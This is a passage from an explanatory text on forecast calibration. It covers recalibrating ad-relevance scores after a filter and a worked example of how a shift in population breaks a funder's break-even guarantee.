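The solution is to recalibrate the scores on the cases that survive the filter. Somani and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression to about 500,000 candidates from the previous week and tested it for 20 days on live searches. The calibration error before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed fewer advertisements, people clicked on a larger share of them, and revenue per search page didn't change significantly. The researchers work for the company that runs the system, but they compared randomly assigned searches, which makes the result fairly convincing.

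Unlike a funder, they also had the advantage of no missing outcomes, because their outcome is a judgment of relevance, which reviewers can make whether or not anyone sees the advertisement. The corrected scores change which advertisements later stages receive, so the company has to refit the correction regularly.

A shift in the population can also make the guarantee fail, even without a filter. In the earlier example, the adviser forecast 0.5 for 30 experienced teams, of which 25 succeeded, and for 30 new teams, of which 5 succeeded. Suppose the next 60 projects forecast at 0.5 come from 15 experienced teams and 45 new ones. If each group succeeds at the same rate as before, only 20 of the 60 projects will succeed, and the funder, who expected to break even, will lose 20.

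Forecasts that are unbiased for each action within each category would stay unbiased for each action after this change in the mix, as long as the forecasts and success rates in each combination of action and category stay the same. Kim and Perdomo prove a more general result for predictors that keep their guarantee across a chosen collection of reweighted populations. Their result doesn't cover applicants who respond to the rule itself, for example by adding an experienced name to a weak team. The category then contains different kinds of teams than it did in the old record, and the funder needs outcomes from the new applicants to find out how far the forecasts are off.
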